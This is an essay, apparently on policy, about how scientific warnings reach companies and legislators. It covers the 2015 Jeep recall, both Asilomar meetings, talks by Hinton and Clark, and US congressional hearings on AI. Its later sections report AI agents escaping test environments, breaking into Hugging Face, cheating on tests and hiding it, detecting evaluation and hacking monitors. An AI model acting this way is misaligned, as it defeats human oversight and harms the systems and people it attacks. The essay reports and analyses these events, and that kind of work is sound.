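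Most of the dates below come from a chronology that FCA US (2015), Fiat Chrysler's American arm, gave to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2014 | A security test by an outside firm finds the flaw, and the supplier starts work on improvements |
| July 2014 | The first improvements go into newly built 2015 models |
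| October 2014 | Miller and Valasek contact the company and tell it they plan to speak at Black Hat |
| 16 July 2015 | The company releases a software update for all affected vehicles |
| 20 July 2015 | NHTSA receives the researchers' report |
| 21 July 2015 | A magazine, Wired, describes the researchers taking control of a moving Jeep, and NHTSA asks for a recall |
| 23 July 2015 | The company agrees to recall about 1.4 million vehicles, and the mobile network finishes blocking remote access |
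| 5 August 2015 | Scheduled date of the Black Hat talk |

The recall came before the talk, so the talk itself can't have caused it, but the prospect of the talk may have. The company had known about the flaw for 18 months when it offered an update to existing owners, 20 days before the talk. Miller told Scientific American that the conference was why everything was "coming to a head". Miller has an interest in this account, but the company's chronology contains only a weak alternative explanation, that it was collecting improvements to release together.

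The publicity helps explain why the company went from offering an update to recalling the vehicles. A recall is a stronger remedy than an update that owners install only if they hear about it, because the company must formally notify owners and report its progress to the regulator. NHTSA had known the outline of the problem since a call with the company on 15 July, and it asked for a recall on the day the article appeared. It had also received the researchers' report the day before, so the article may not have been the only reason. Fiat Chrysler maintained that the flaw was not a safety defect in the legal sense but recalled the vehicles anyway. It was in a poor position to argue, since the regulator was about to fine it a record $105 million over its handling of 23 other recalls.

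By July 2017 the company had fixed 1,397,612 of the 1,416,832 recalled vehicles, or nearly 99%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017). This was a clear change in practice. NHTSA found no confirmed case of a criminal using the flaw, according to its *ODI Resume* (2016), so the companies were responding to a warning and not to an accident. Two senators introduced a bill on vehicle cybersecurity the week of the recall, but it never passed.

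PBS reported that the researchers had been sharing their findings with Fiat Chrysler for months, which helped the company prepare the update, but that the company condemned their plan to publish details alongside the talk. Publishing details can help criminals attack people who have not yet installed the fix. This is the main argument against using a conference as a deadline, and it is stronger when repairs take a long time.

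### Does a deadline speed up repairs?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, studied how long software companies took to fix many different flaws. They found that public disclosure made a company that had not yet released a fix nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Companies also responded faster to more severe flaws.

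The blog Shape of Code (2016) plotted data from the same research group, covering 2001 to 2003, and challenged the popular belief that publicity makes companies fix flaws faster. A simple plot can mislead if researchers tend to report the worst flaws privately, because companies would fix those quickly anyway. The statistical model of Arora and colleagues accounted for severity, so its contrary result deserves more weight, though flaws were not randomly assigned to public or private disclosure.

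Their finding is about publication in general, and most published flaws are not disclosed at conferences. A conference adds a date that the researcher can't easily move and that reporters already have on their calendars. Any fixed date could have the same effect. Gender Shades worked in much the same way, since the companies received private notice well before the conference talk.

A scheduled talk works as a deadline only if the warning concerns a specific fault that a specific company can repair. An AI company that learns of a flaw in its product's safeguards is in roughly the same position as Fiat Chrysler. A warning that a company's future models may escape human control sets no such deadline, because nothing in particular will happen to the company on the day of the talk.

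### Asilomar, 1975 and 2017

Retreats have a good reputation among scientists largely because of a meeting in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the California coast. About 150 people, mostly biologists, met to decide how to handle experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Some researchers had already paused the riskiest work. Participants agreed on stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments, and in June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made similar precautions a condition of its grants.

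The Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA changed laboratory practice and was followed by NIH guidelines that were close to binding. But NIH had created an advisory committee on the subject in October 1974, before the conference, so it would probably have written some guidelines anyway. The conference had more influence on what the guidelines contained than on whether they were written. It also helped that the scientists who gave the warning were the ones who would have to follow the rules, and that one funder could impose them on most American laboratories in the field.

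In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, held a conference on AI at Asilomar, California. Participants discussed a list of proposed principles, and the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90% of participants supported. Under one principle, developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under another, AI systems that improve themselves should be strictly controlled. People from the leading companies signed the principles, including Demis Hassabis of DeepMind and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI.

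The warning reached the right people, and they said they believed it. The 90% rule that produced this agreement also limited its value, because a principle that nearly everyone in a varied group accepts is unlikely to require a significant sacrifice from any of them. No principle set a date, a threshold or a penalty. The closest a company came to adopting one was OpenAI's charter of April 2018, which promised that if a safety-conscious rival came close to building human-level AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. That promise resembles the principle about cutting corners, but OpenAI's founders already held such views, which is partly why they were at the meeting. Seven years after Asilomar, Bengio and Hinton complained in Science that companies were racing.

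In August 2018 California's legislature passed a resolution, ACR 215, in support of the 23 principles. Advocates have described it as legislation, but it is a stated government commitment that imposed no duties on anyone. The legislators endorsed a published list that thousands of people had signed online, so by then the principles were working more like an open letter than the product of a retreat. There is little evidence that the resolution contributed to SB 53, the binding law passed in 2025.

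### A warning that began with an invitation

The Spiez Convergence is a small meeting that a Swiss government laboratory holds every two years to identify scientific developments that could affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. For the 2021 meeting, the organisers asked an American company that uses AI to discover medicines to speak about how others might misuse such software. The company's scientists later wrote that they had not seriously considered the question before. They looked into it, found the answer alarming, and reported this at the meeting.

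Here the host prompted a new warning rather than just selecting an existing one. Without its question, the warning would not have existed, or would at least have come later and from someone else. This is the strongest argument for small expert meetings, and it will not show up in counts of laws and policies.

Most of the audience were specialists in weapons control, who could not change how drug companies manage their software. The warning reached a wider public in March 2022, when the company's scientists and co-authors from King's College London and the Swiss laboratory published a short paper, *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, in Nature Machine Intelligence. Newspapers covered it widely, and people who write about AI and weapons have cited it ever since.

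The body that oversees the chemical weapons treaty held a global conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024. By then ChatGPT had put AI on the agenda of nearly every international organisation, so the Spiez warning was at most one of many reasons for the conference. The warning led to no known binding rule. It certainly drew attention and plausibly helped put AI on the official agenda, but there is no good evidence that it had any greater effect.

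### Hinton at Ai4

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for work on the neural networks behind current AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers. He gave a keynote at Ai4 on 12 August 2025, which Egan reports for CNN in *The ‘godfather of AI’ reveals the only way humanity can survive superintelligent AI*. Hinton argued that any capable AI system with goals will find it useful to stay in operation and gain more control, because both help with almost any other goal. Companies hope to keep such systems submissive, but he thinks this will fail once the systems are much cleverer than people. He proposed instead giving AI something like a mother's concern for her child, though he admitted that he did not know how to do that technically.

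The following day Fei-Fei Li, who had co-led California's expert group, told the same conference that this was the wrong way to frame the problem. Emmett Shear, briefly OpenAI's interim chief executive, agreed that AI systems would keep misbehaving but preferred to aim for cooperation between people and machines. An executive who attended all three sessions would have heard three different remedies but no instructions on what to do.

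News organisations around the world covered Hinton's speech, but no company is known to have changed how it trains its models because of it. One likely reason is the audience, since a firm that buys AI software for its call centre can't redesign the underlying model. Such a firm could refuse to buy until the supplier proves that the model is safe, but Hinton did not ask for that, and a show that promotes AI adoption is an odd place to ask for it. The organisers also risked little by booking a famous critic who proposed a research project as the remedy.

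Hinton doesn't seem to expect persuasion to work on the companies. That same week he told Fortune (2025) that short-term profits were driving their research. In April he had said that the companies were lobbying for less regulation and that the public would have to put pressure on governments (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). On that view, reporters are the audience that matters at a trade show, and speaking there has only a small advantage over giving a press interview.

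Hinton made a similar case at the Sana Summit, another corporate AI event, which Fortune (2026) covered in June. He returned to Ai4 in August 2026 and said that people would not keep control of AI systems simply by outthinking them. Egypt Independent's report of the remark also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed in July that their models had escaped from test environments and hacked into other systems, and that Meta disclosed a similar breach the week of the conference. These incidents made the warning easier to believe, but they also make it nearly impossible to attribute any later government action to the 2026 speech. No official response is known to have cited it.

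### Jack Clark at The Curve

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder who later put his name to the Cambridge paper on an intelligence explosion, spoke in early October 2025 at The Curve, a Berkeley conference for people who work on or worry about advanced AI. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compares humanity to a child who sees shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark said, the light shows "a real and mysterious creature".

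Clark supported the image with two pieces of evidence. Anthropic's newest model at the time, Sonnet 4.5, more often behaved as though it knew it was an AI system. AI tools were also already writing some of the code for their successors, though Clark said this was not yet self-improving AI. Clark asked little of companies directly, but urged the public to demand that they publish data on jobs, mental health and models that misbehave, so that a system of disclosure would exist before a crisis.

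Clark thought the technology would go further than anyone expected, "other than perhaps the people in this audience". The remark illustrates the selection effect, since most listeners at The Curve needed no persuading. This made the conference a comfortable place to give the warning, but it also meant the speech could change few minds there. Clark seems to have recognised this, and ended by urging the audience to take their worries "beyond these venues".

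On 13 October Clark posted the text online. The next day David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, responded on X. Anthropic, Sacks wrote, was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and was mainly to blame for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting start-ups. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, reported the exchange for Bloomberg. Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit the companies it is supposed to control. (Whether warnings from companies do serve their interests is a question about the speaker more than the place.)

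The warning reached the White House within a day of the post, which suggests that the post got it there more than the conference did. But Sacks did not believe the warning, so the second condition was not met. His complaint about state regulation also suggests that the speech was not his real grievance. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which became law shortly before the conference. Sacks would probably have objected to Anthropic's politics whatever Clark had said in Berkeley.

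Others took Clark's side. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged the fear sincere and the quarrel a real disagreement about the technology. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, reported that the investor Reid Hoffman also defended Anthropic and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a rebuttal stressing the company's agreement with Vice President JD Vance. The dispute brought the warning plenty of attention, but much of it was about Anthropic's motives and little about whether AI systems were becoming harder to understand.

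Federal policy then moved the other way when President Trump signed an order in December 2025 telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The speech doesn't explain the order, since Sacks had already supported an attempt in Congress to block such laws that summer. In August 2026, after leaving the White House, Sacks was still accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture (Fortune, 2026).

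## Legislative hearings and private briefings

A scientist whose warning companies ignore can take it to legislators, who have the power to compel them to act. The argument for testifying is that legislators hold hearings to learn about problems and pass laws based on what they learn. The main problem with this argument is a selection effect, since the people running a hearing may have decided what to do before it begins.

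### How a congressional hearing works

Congress divides its work among committees by subject. The chair, who belongs to the majority party, decides whether to hold a hearing and makes the final decision on most witnesses. On every Senate committee except Appropriations, the minority party's members can call their own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings*, they rarely invoke this rule formally because the two parties usually agree on the witnesses.

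The chair then sends each witness a letter of invitation. Most people accept, the Congressional Research Service notes, because they see testifying as a valuable chance to publicise their views. If a witness declines, the committee can issue a subpoena, a legal order to appear, but the Service stresses that the committee has no duty to do so. A chief executive who does not want to answer questions can therefore often stay away.

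Witnesses send in a written statement beforehand, at least a day ahead in the Senate, and then summarise it aloud, typically in about five minutes. In the House, each member has five minutes to question each witness, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*. Any time the member spends making a speech leaves less for the answers. Senate committees must publish a transcript or recording of every public meeting, as Heitshusen (2017) explains in *Senate Committee Hearings*, and House committees usually publish transcripts too. The detailed evidence goes into the written statement, where legislative staff can find it months later.

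### Whom committees invite

*How Are Politicians Informed?* (Ban, Park and You, 2023) gives the most complete account of who testifies before Congress, covering 74,082 hearings and 755,540 witnesses from 1960 to 2018. About 25% of the witnesses were federal officials, 8.9% came from corporations, and 8.5% came from universities and think tanks combined. Roughly a fifth as many witnesses testified in recent Congresses as in the late 1970s.

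Ban and colleagues compared House hearings on a specific bill with hearings that had no bill attached. Committees invited relatively more researchers, officials and corporations when there was no bill. When there was one, they invited more witnesses overall, and a larger share came from labour unions, trade associations and membership groups. They think the difference arises because a chair who has not yet taken a position is free to hear from experts, while a chair with a bill to pass wants to know who will support it and to build a case for it.

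If this is right, a scientist is most likely to be useful before anyone has written a bill, though that is also when a binding rule is furthest away.

LegBranch's *Learning about legislative learning*, which describes data on every House hearing on environmental protection from 1988 to 2014, seems to point the other way. On average, committees invited about one more environmental group when considering a bill than when exploring or investigating a subject. The researchers conclude that Congress turns to expertise when it writes laws. But one of their examples is a 2011 hearing on wildlife bills where the environmental groups included Safari Club International, which represents hunters, and a foundation started by a television actor. These groups may be well informed, but they also have members or fans, so the finding fits Ban and colleagues' explanation at least as well.

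Ban and colleagues also found that party politics affects who is invited to testify. When the House majority and the president belonged to different parties, the share of witnesses who were federal officials fell by 2.6 percentage points, and the share from universities and think tanks rose by two points, from an average of about 9%. Committees apparently wanted less help from the other party's administration. Divided government therefore makes a university researcher slightly more likely to be invited, regardless of the danger the researcher wants to describe.

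In 1995 the new Republican leaders of the House eliminated the Office of Technology Assessment, an agency that had advised Congress on science and technology since the 1970s. The share of research witnesses called by the two House committees that had depended on it most then fell by at least 24% compared with other committees. Ban and colleagues infer that the agency's staff had helped committees work out which scientists to call, so closing it also reduced Congress's access to outside experts.

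In *Social scientists' testimony before Congress in the United States between 1946-2016*, Maher, Seguin and colleagues (2020) searched 879,960 testimonies for those given by people with advanced degrees in economics, political science, psychology, sociology or anthropology. They found 15,506, or about 1.8%. Economists testified more than four times as often as political scientists and more than ten times as often as sociologists. The count leaves out computer scientists and physicists, so it doesn't show how often Congress hears from scientists in general. Maher and colleagues note that their data cannot show what influence the testimony had.

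#### Academics and new issues

For AI, the most relevant research on invitations is probably Dye's working paper *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty*, which examines when committees turn to academics. In Dye's theory, think tanks and government agencies avoid studying problems that may never reach the agenda, because they depend on politicians or donors who want useful answers to current questions. Academics earn promotion by impressing other academics, so they can spend years on a subject that no politician has heard of. When the subject becomes political, they are among the few people who know anything about it.

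To test this, Dye measured how new each hearing's subject was. One measure counted the words in a hearing's official summary that had never appeared in summaries of earlier hearings on the same broad topic, so the first hearing to mention Bitcoin would score highly. Another used a language model to estimate how much the summary differed in meaning from those of the previous five Congresses. Dye then related these scores to the share of witnesses who were researchers at major research universities, controlling for committee, topic, period and the party in control.

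When the subject was new, academics made up a larger share of witnesses, while think tanks and federal agencies made up a smaller share. Moving from a fairly familiar subject to a fairly unfamiliar one raised the predicted academic share by about six percentage points. Dye's charts show predictions for the House Science Committee, which hears from unusually many academics, so the shift on a typical committee is probably much smaller. Academics appeared at only 21% of all hearings from 1969 to 2021.

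AI may not follow this pattern for much longer, if it ever did. Much of the research on dangerous AI behaviour takes place inside AI companies or at small non-profits, and only one of the five witnesses at the September 2026 Senate hearing on AI agents, described below, was a professor.

These studies suggest that the selection effect occurs twice in a hearing, because the chair chooses the subject and then most of the witnesses. The chair's later support for a bill is therefore poor evidence that the testimony worked, as with Senator Wirth in 1988. Support from members who had previously taken the opposite view is much better evidence.

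### What legislators do with the science they hear

Even a well-chosen witness may be helping legislators defend a position rather than form one. For *Science communication in Congress*, Akerlof, Lemos and colleagues (2023) interviewed 58 congressional staff members who handled energy, natural resources and science, and surveyed 68 scientists and engineers who had spent a year working in Congress on fellowships. They asked whether each office already had a position on the issues it was working on. Using science to defend an existing position counted as "strategic" use, and using it to form one counted as "substantive" use.

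Most use of science was strategic. Faunalytics' *Congress Treats Science As A Rhetorical Tool*, a summary of the study, reports 73% strategic and 19% substantive use among staff, with nearly the same split among the fellows. Azma (2024), in *Comparing Scientists' and Non-Scientists' Use of Science in Congress*, reports a talk in which Akerlof gave figures of 70% and 30%. The fellows had far more scientific training than the other staff, so the pattern seems to come from how Congress works rather than from ignorance of science.

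Staff also found it harder to use science when their office had not made up its mind. In those cases 94% said they lacked time, compared with 67% when defending a position, and they were more likely not to know whom to contact. An undecided office has to find evidence itself, whereas advocacy groups are keen to supply it to an office that agrees with them.

Testimony can still be useful, because an ally who already believes a warning may need good arguments to persuade colleagues. The study also covered some of the most partisan subjects in American politics. A letter from the same research group in *Helping Scientists and Engineers Work With Congress* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2025) suggests that the best opportunity for influence is on new issues where the parties have not yet taken sides.

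Where the parties have taken sides, they cite different papers even on the same subject. When Furnas and colleagues matched Democratic and Republican committee documents with nearly identical titles, including two hearings on paid family leave, the partisan gap in citations remained.

#### Does tone matter?

The political scientist Maya Kornberg thinks scientists make it harder to communicate with legislators by sounding unsure. In *It Isn't Just What You Say about Science* (Scientific American, 2021), Kornberg describes using software to count words that express doubt or certainty in 1,364 pieces of testimony from 456 hearings of eight committees, held between 2011 and 2020. Testimony to the House Science Committee, which heard from the most academics, had the most tentative words and the fewest certain ones. Kornberg also interviewed more than 65 legislators, staff members and witnesses.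 A congressman trained in physics said that scientists present data and then a conclusion, while politicians have to begin with the conclusion.

The word counts compare committees, so they don't show that an individual scientist who sounds confident is more persuasive. Kornberg's best example of success is a June 2015 hearing on gene editing, for which a staff member picked speakers because they were forthright. Federal funding for the technology rose from $5 million in 2011 to $1.1 billion in 2018, but it would very likely have risen sharply without the hearing, because a much easier method of editing genes appeared in 2012 and spread through laboratories worldwide.

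Scientists can safely follow Kornberg's advice to state the conclusion first. The advice to sound more certain is riskier, because opponents can use one exaggerated claim to dismiss the rest. Hansen's testimony, which expressed different levels of confidence in the warming and in its cause, is a good model.

There is some evidence that testimony at legislative hearings affects the law. In *Evidence and argument in policymaking*, Apollonio and Bero (2009) coded the arguments in written and spoken testimony on workplace smoking laws in six US states and compared them with the strength of the final laws. States where witnesses discussed scientific evidence more tended to pass laws that protected health better. With only six states, a few unusual cases could produce this result. Legislators who wanted a strong law may also have invited more scientists, so the testimony may not have caused the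 stronger laws.

### Private contact with legislators

A private meeting removes some of the incentives that make hearings theatrical. A legislator can ask a basic question without looking foolish on television, and can change position without having to explain it. The best evidence on whether such contact works comes from a randomised trial with the US Congress.

Crowley, Scott and colleagues (2021), in *Lawmakers' Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, randomly assigned 96 congressional offices to two groups. One group took part in the Research-to-Policy Collaboration, a programme in which trained staff asked each office what it was working on and what evidence it needed. The staff then assembled researchers who knew the subject, trained them to work with legislators, and set up meetings, which could lead to fact sheets, comments on a draft bill, or testimony. The other group received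 only publicly available research materials. All the work concerned policy on children and families, and the programme's rules did not allow lobbying.

The trial began in early 2019. After about six months, the researchers surveyed the offices and examined the bills that they had introduced.

| Outcome | Result for offices in the programme, compared with the others |
|---|---|
| Valued research for understanding an issue | 7% higher |
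| Valued research for deciding a specific policy | No clear difference |
| Valued research for defending a position | No clear difference |
| Introduced a bill that referred to research | 23.3% more offices |
| Introduced a bill on children or families without such a reference | 20.8% fewer offices |
| Introduced any bill on children or families | No clear difference |

The result about bills matters most because it records what offices did rather than what they told a survey, but it doesn't prove influence on policy. A bill counted if it mentioned research findings or merely called for a study, which is easy to add. Crowley and colleagues didn't measure whether the bills were better or whether any passed, and most bills never pass. The survey result is weaker still. Its p-value was 0.04, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in 25, and the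 question was one of three similar ones. The researchers had also developed the programme they were testing.

Even so, the random assignment removes the selection effect that biases most other evidence about legislators. Unlike a typical risk warning, the programme began with what the office wanted to know. A scientist who warns that AI may escape human control is asking the office to take up a new subject. Crowley and colleagues' result suggests that it would help the scientist to find out first which bills the office is already working on.

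#### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI, a British campaign group, has tried private briefings about AI on a larger scale. It reported in May 2025 that it had briefed more than 70 members of the UK Parliament and the devolved legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland since late 2024. Its staff said that few of these politicians knew much about the subject. The group asked them to support a public statement that recognised the risk of human extinction from AI and called for binding rules on the most powerful systems. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had signed.

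The signatures are a real result, since signing such a statement carries a small political risk and many signatories had shown no public interest in the question before. The warning reached people with some power, and many of them apparently believed it. But the politicians who agreed to a meeting were probably more receptive than those who did not reply, and ControlAI had no comparison group. The signatories also spoke only for themselves, and the government controls most of what Parliament passes. Labour had already promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 election manifesto, so the signatories were partly asking the government to keep that promise. The briefings may have prepared Parliament for Burnham's announcement of November 2026, but this is a guess, since Burnham credited others.

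#### Closed meetings in the US Senate

In the autumn of 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI, the first of which included the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Tesla. Schumer reported that everyone present raised a hand when asked whether government should play a role in regulating AI. In May 2024 he and three colleagues published a "roadmap" that recommended at least $32 billion a year for AI research outside defence and left most questions about regulation to the committees. The forums reached most of the Senate, but no binding rule on AI companies followed from the roadmap. Like the principles agreed at Asilomar in 2017, the agreement that government should play a role did not commit anyone to specific action.

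Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, called another closed Senate briefing on AI for 16 September 2026. He was already a critic of the AI companies and had called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, so the briefing's purpose was to reach other senators. Because the meeting was closed, there is no transcript showing which arguments impressed them. Senators blocked a bill on 29 September, which is a discouraging sign about the Senate's readiness to act. It isn't evidence about the briefing's effect, since outsiders can't tell how any senator would have behaved without it.

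An expert may have more influence in a private briefing than in a hearing, but will get less credit for it. Private briefings also have drawbacks for everyone else. Outsiders cannot correct mistaken claims made in them, and companies with full-time lobbyists can get many more such meetings than academics can.

### What followed six hearings on AI

Every hearing puts its subject on the official agenda, so it is more useful to compare hearings by whether they led to anything more. The table gives the highest level of uptake that can reasonably be credited, at least partly, to each hearing.

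| Hearing | Main warning or request | What followed | Uptake credited to the hearing |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, May 2019 | Face recognition threatens civil rights | Bills, but no federal limit on police use | Official agenda |
| Senate, May 2023 | Altman asks for licences for powerful AI models | A framework from two senators, but no licensing law | Official agenda |
| Senate, May 2025 | Altman opposes approval before release | No approval requirement | Official agenda |
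| Senate, September 2025 | Chatbots endanger teenagers | Safety measures at OpenAI, and bills | Stated commitment, and possibly some changed practice |
| Senate, September 2026 | AI agents are escaping control | Too recent to tell | Official agenda |
| New York City Council, October 2026 | Dangers of AI | Too recent to tell | Official agenda |

#### Face recognition, May 2019

On 22 May 2019 the House Oversight Committee heard from Joy Buolamwini, who had published an audit of face-analysis software the year before, and from law and civil liberties experts. Conditions looked unusually good because there was more agreement between the parties than at most hearings. The committee's Democratic chair, Elijah Cummings, and its senior Republican, Jim Jordan, both worried that police and the FBI were using the technology without clear rules, and Jordan called for a time-out.

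The committee held two more hearings, the last in January 2020. Cummings had died in October 2019, and the committee did not produce the law that its members had discussed. Later bills for a federal moratorium, including the one revived in September 2026, have not passed. San Francisco's supervisors voted on 14 May, before the 22 May hearing, to ban city agencies from using face recognition, so the ban did not result from the hearing, although it is sometimes mentioned as a success.

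The leaders of both parties accepted much of the warning, but they had no pressing reason to act that month. When the protests of June 2020 gave them one, the companies acted first.

#### Sam Altman in 2023 and 2025

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, six months after the release of ChatGPT. He said that the technology could go badly wrong and proposed a new federal agency that would license AI models above a certain level of capability and revoke the licences of companies that broke its safety standards. Independent auditors would check compliance. The senators were receptive, and one asked whether Altman would be qualified to run the new rules. Altman declined, saying he wanted to keep his job at OpenAI. Christina Montgomery of IBM, who also testified, argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of creating a new agency.

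In September 2023 the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, and its senior Republican, Josh Hawley, published a framework that included licences for the most advanced models. The framework clearly links the hearing to the official agenda, but Congress never passed a licensing law.

The White House did more, but probably not because of the hearing. Vice President Kamala Harris had already met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google on 4 May 2023, before Altman testified. Leading companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House in July. In October, President Biden signed an order requiring companies to tell the government when they trained very large models and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025.

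Altman testified again on 8 May 2025, this time before the Senate Commerce Committee, chaired by Republican Ted Cruz. Cruz asked how harmful it would be for the United States to copy Europe and require government approval in advance. Altman said it would be "disastrous".

The warning had changed and was now about losing ground to foreign competitors. The Senate did not adopt an approval requirement, but the fourth condition fails because Congress had not been close to adopting one. A few days after Altman spoke, House Republicans proposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, though drafting must have begun before his testimony. The Senate removed the ban in July by 99 votes to 1.

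Altman was the witness both times, which makes the two appearances useful to compare. He argued for licences in 2023, when the people running the hearing wanted to regulate. In 2025 the chair wanted to prevent regulation, and Altman argued against requiring government approval. His views may have changed sincerely, as the politics and the competition had both changed a great deal. But each time his testimony supported what the chair already wanted to do, and it did not settle what Congress did in either case.

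#### Chatbots and teenagers, September 2025

The hearing with the quickest apparent effect took place on 16 September 2025, before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that Hawley chaired. Three parents described how chatbots had harmed their children. One was Matthew Raine, whose 16-year-old son Adam had died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Most of their testimony was a complaint in the sense used here, because it concerned harm that had already happened. They also warned that other children were at risk, and two expert witnesses gave warnings as well, one from the American Psychological Association and one from the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media.

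Hours before the hearing, OpenAI announced that it was building a system to estimate users' ages and would treat people as under 18 when in doubt. ChatGPT would not flirt with teenagers or discuss suicide with them, even in fiction. If a teenager seemed suicidal, the company would try to contact the parents and, if there was imminent danger, the authorities. It released parental controls on 29 September and began using the age estimates in January 2026.

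The hearing probably explains the date of the announcement. In the Jeep case, the company likewise offered its update shortly before a talk it knew was coming. Josh Golin, who runs the children's advocacy group Fairplay, told reporters that technology companies often make such announcements on the eve of a damaging hearing.

The hearing explains much less of the announcement's content. Raine's family had sued OpenAI on 26 August, and the company had promised parental controls a week later. On 11 September the Federal Trade Commission demanded information from seven companies about chatbots and children. A lawsuit over a death threatens a company with damages and the release of its internal documents, and would probably have forced some of these changes without a hearing. The announcement therefore deserves the grade of stated commitment, and a good part of the credit belongs to the lawsuit.

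Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would bar AI companions for minors, on 28 October. Hawley had also joined the Democrat Dick Durbin in September on a bill that would let people sue the makers of harmful AI systems. Neither bill had become law by the end of 2025. California passed a law on companion chatbots, which Newsom signed on 13 October, but the legislature had approved it the week before the hearing.

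#### "Rogue AI", September 2026

On 30 September 2026 Hawley chaired a hearing of a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". The immediate reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July. Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026).

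Altman's absence mattered more than it might have at another hearing. The five witnesses could describe the problem and ask for rules, but none could promise that OpenAI would change anything. In 2025, the prospect of a hearing had at least coincided with an announcement.

| Witness | Position | What the witness asked for or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Ohm | Law professor, Georgetown University | Clear new laws, including strict liability when AI agents kill or injure people or damage critical infrastructure |
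| Marius Hobbhahn | Head of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception | Independent testing throughout development, better monitoring, and models whose reasoning people can still read |
| Chris Painter | President of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models | An account of how the agents cheated on tests and tried to hide it |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Head of the AI Futures Project and former OpenAI researcher | More openness about AI companies, and less computing power for automating AI research |
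| Kurt Gaudette | Senior vice president at Dragos, an industrial security firm | Updated rules for sharing information about cyberattacks, and a clear federal contact for utilities under attack |

(Strict liability means that a company has to pay for damage even if nobody can show that it was careless or meant any harm.)

Kokotajlo's spoken statement, published as Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, is the closest of the five to a scientific warning about the future. Kokotajlo guessed there was about a 50% chance that companies would fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. In that case, people would supervise the work much as a board of directors supervises a company, relying on explanations written by AI systems. Problems would also become harder to notice, because models are increasingly able to detect when someone is testing them, their written reasoning is becoming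 less informative, and they are getting better at hacking the systems that monitor them.

Kokotajlo first asked for transparency, saying that METR had been allowed to investigate only one of several incidents at OpenAI and had six days on the premises. Kokotajlo also asked for computing power to be moved away from automating research. Citing estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic use about half of their computing power for research and development, Kokotajlo suggested something like 10%. The rest could go to safety research and to serving customers more cheaply.

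Kokotajlo also answered the objection Sacks had made to Jack Clark, that industry warnings are a way to capture regulators. If the companies really held back, outsiders would see their progress towards automated research slow down. This is an unusually clear test of whether anyone has acted on a warning, but it requires data that the companies hold, so the second request depends on the first.

The senators were most interested in other questions. Hawley asked why the law shouldn't simply make companies pay for damage that their systems cause. That matched Ohm's advice, but Hawley had sponsored a liability bill a year earlier, so Ohm was reinforcing a view Hawley already held. Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, both worried that slowing down would help China. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, doubted that China's government, which tightly controls the internet, would let AI agents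 operate unchecked. These exchanges suggest that AI had not yet divided the Senate by party as climate change has, which should leave more room for evidence to change minds.

Gallego also prompted the hearing's most useful exchange by asking how far away AI systems were from communicating in ways that people could not interpret. Hobbhahn answered, "Minus 12 months." Researchers had already seen an OpenAI model reason partly in language that people could not fully follow. Hobbhahn added that there was not yet a reliable way to monitor such a system. In a paper, the same answer might have come with a page of qualifications, and a senator probably would not have read it.

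Gaudette's requests are the most likely to become law because they are narrow and face little opposition. Gaudette said that an AI system had helped an attacker try thousands of passwords on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, and that the attack failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. Kokotajlo's second request would take away much of the research capacity of two of the world's most valuable companies. Congress rarely does that because of one hearing, and there is no good evidence so far that this hearing moved Congress beyond the official agenda.

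#### The New York City Council, October 2026

Five days later, on 5 October 2026, the New York City Council held a hearing on AI. Its witnesses included Jacob Coxon, who had publicly resigned from an AI company. A city council has much less power over such companies than Congress does, because it can't easily control how a company in California trains a model. But it can regulate employers and businesses in the city and decide what city agencies buy.

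New York has used the first of these powers before. In 2021 the council passed a law requiring employers to commission independent bias audits of automated tools they use to choose whom to hire or promote. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Lucas Wright and colleagues then checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18, partly because the law lets employers decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. The council can therefore pass binding rules on AI, but a rule about how businesses use AI would not address a warning about how companies build it.

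## Open letters by scientists and public figures

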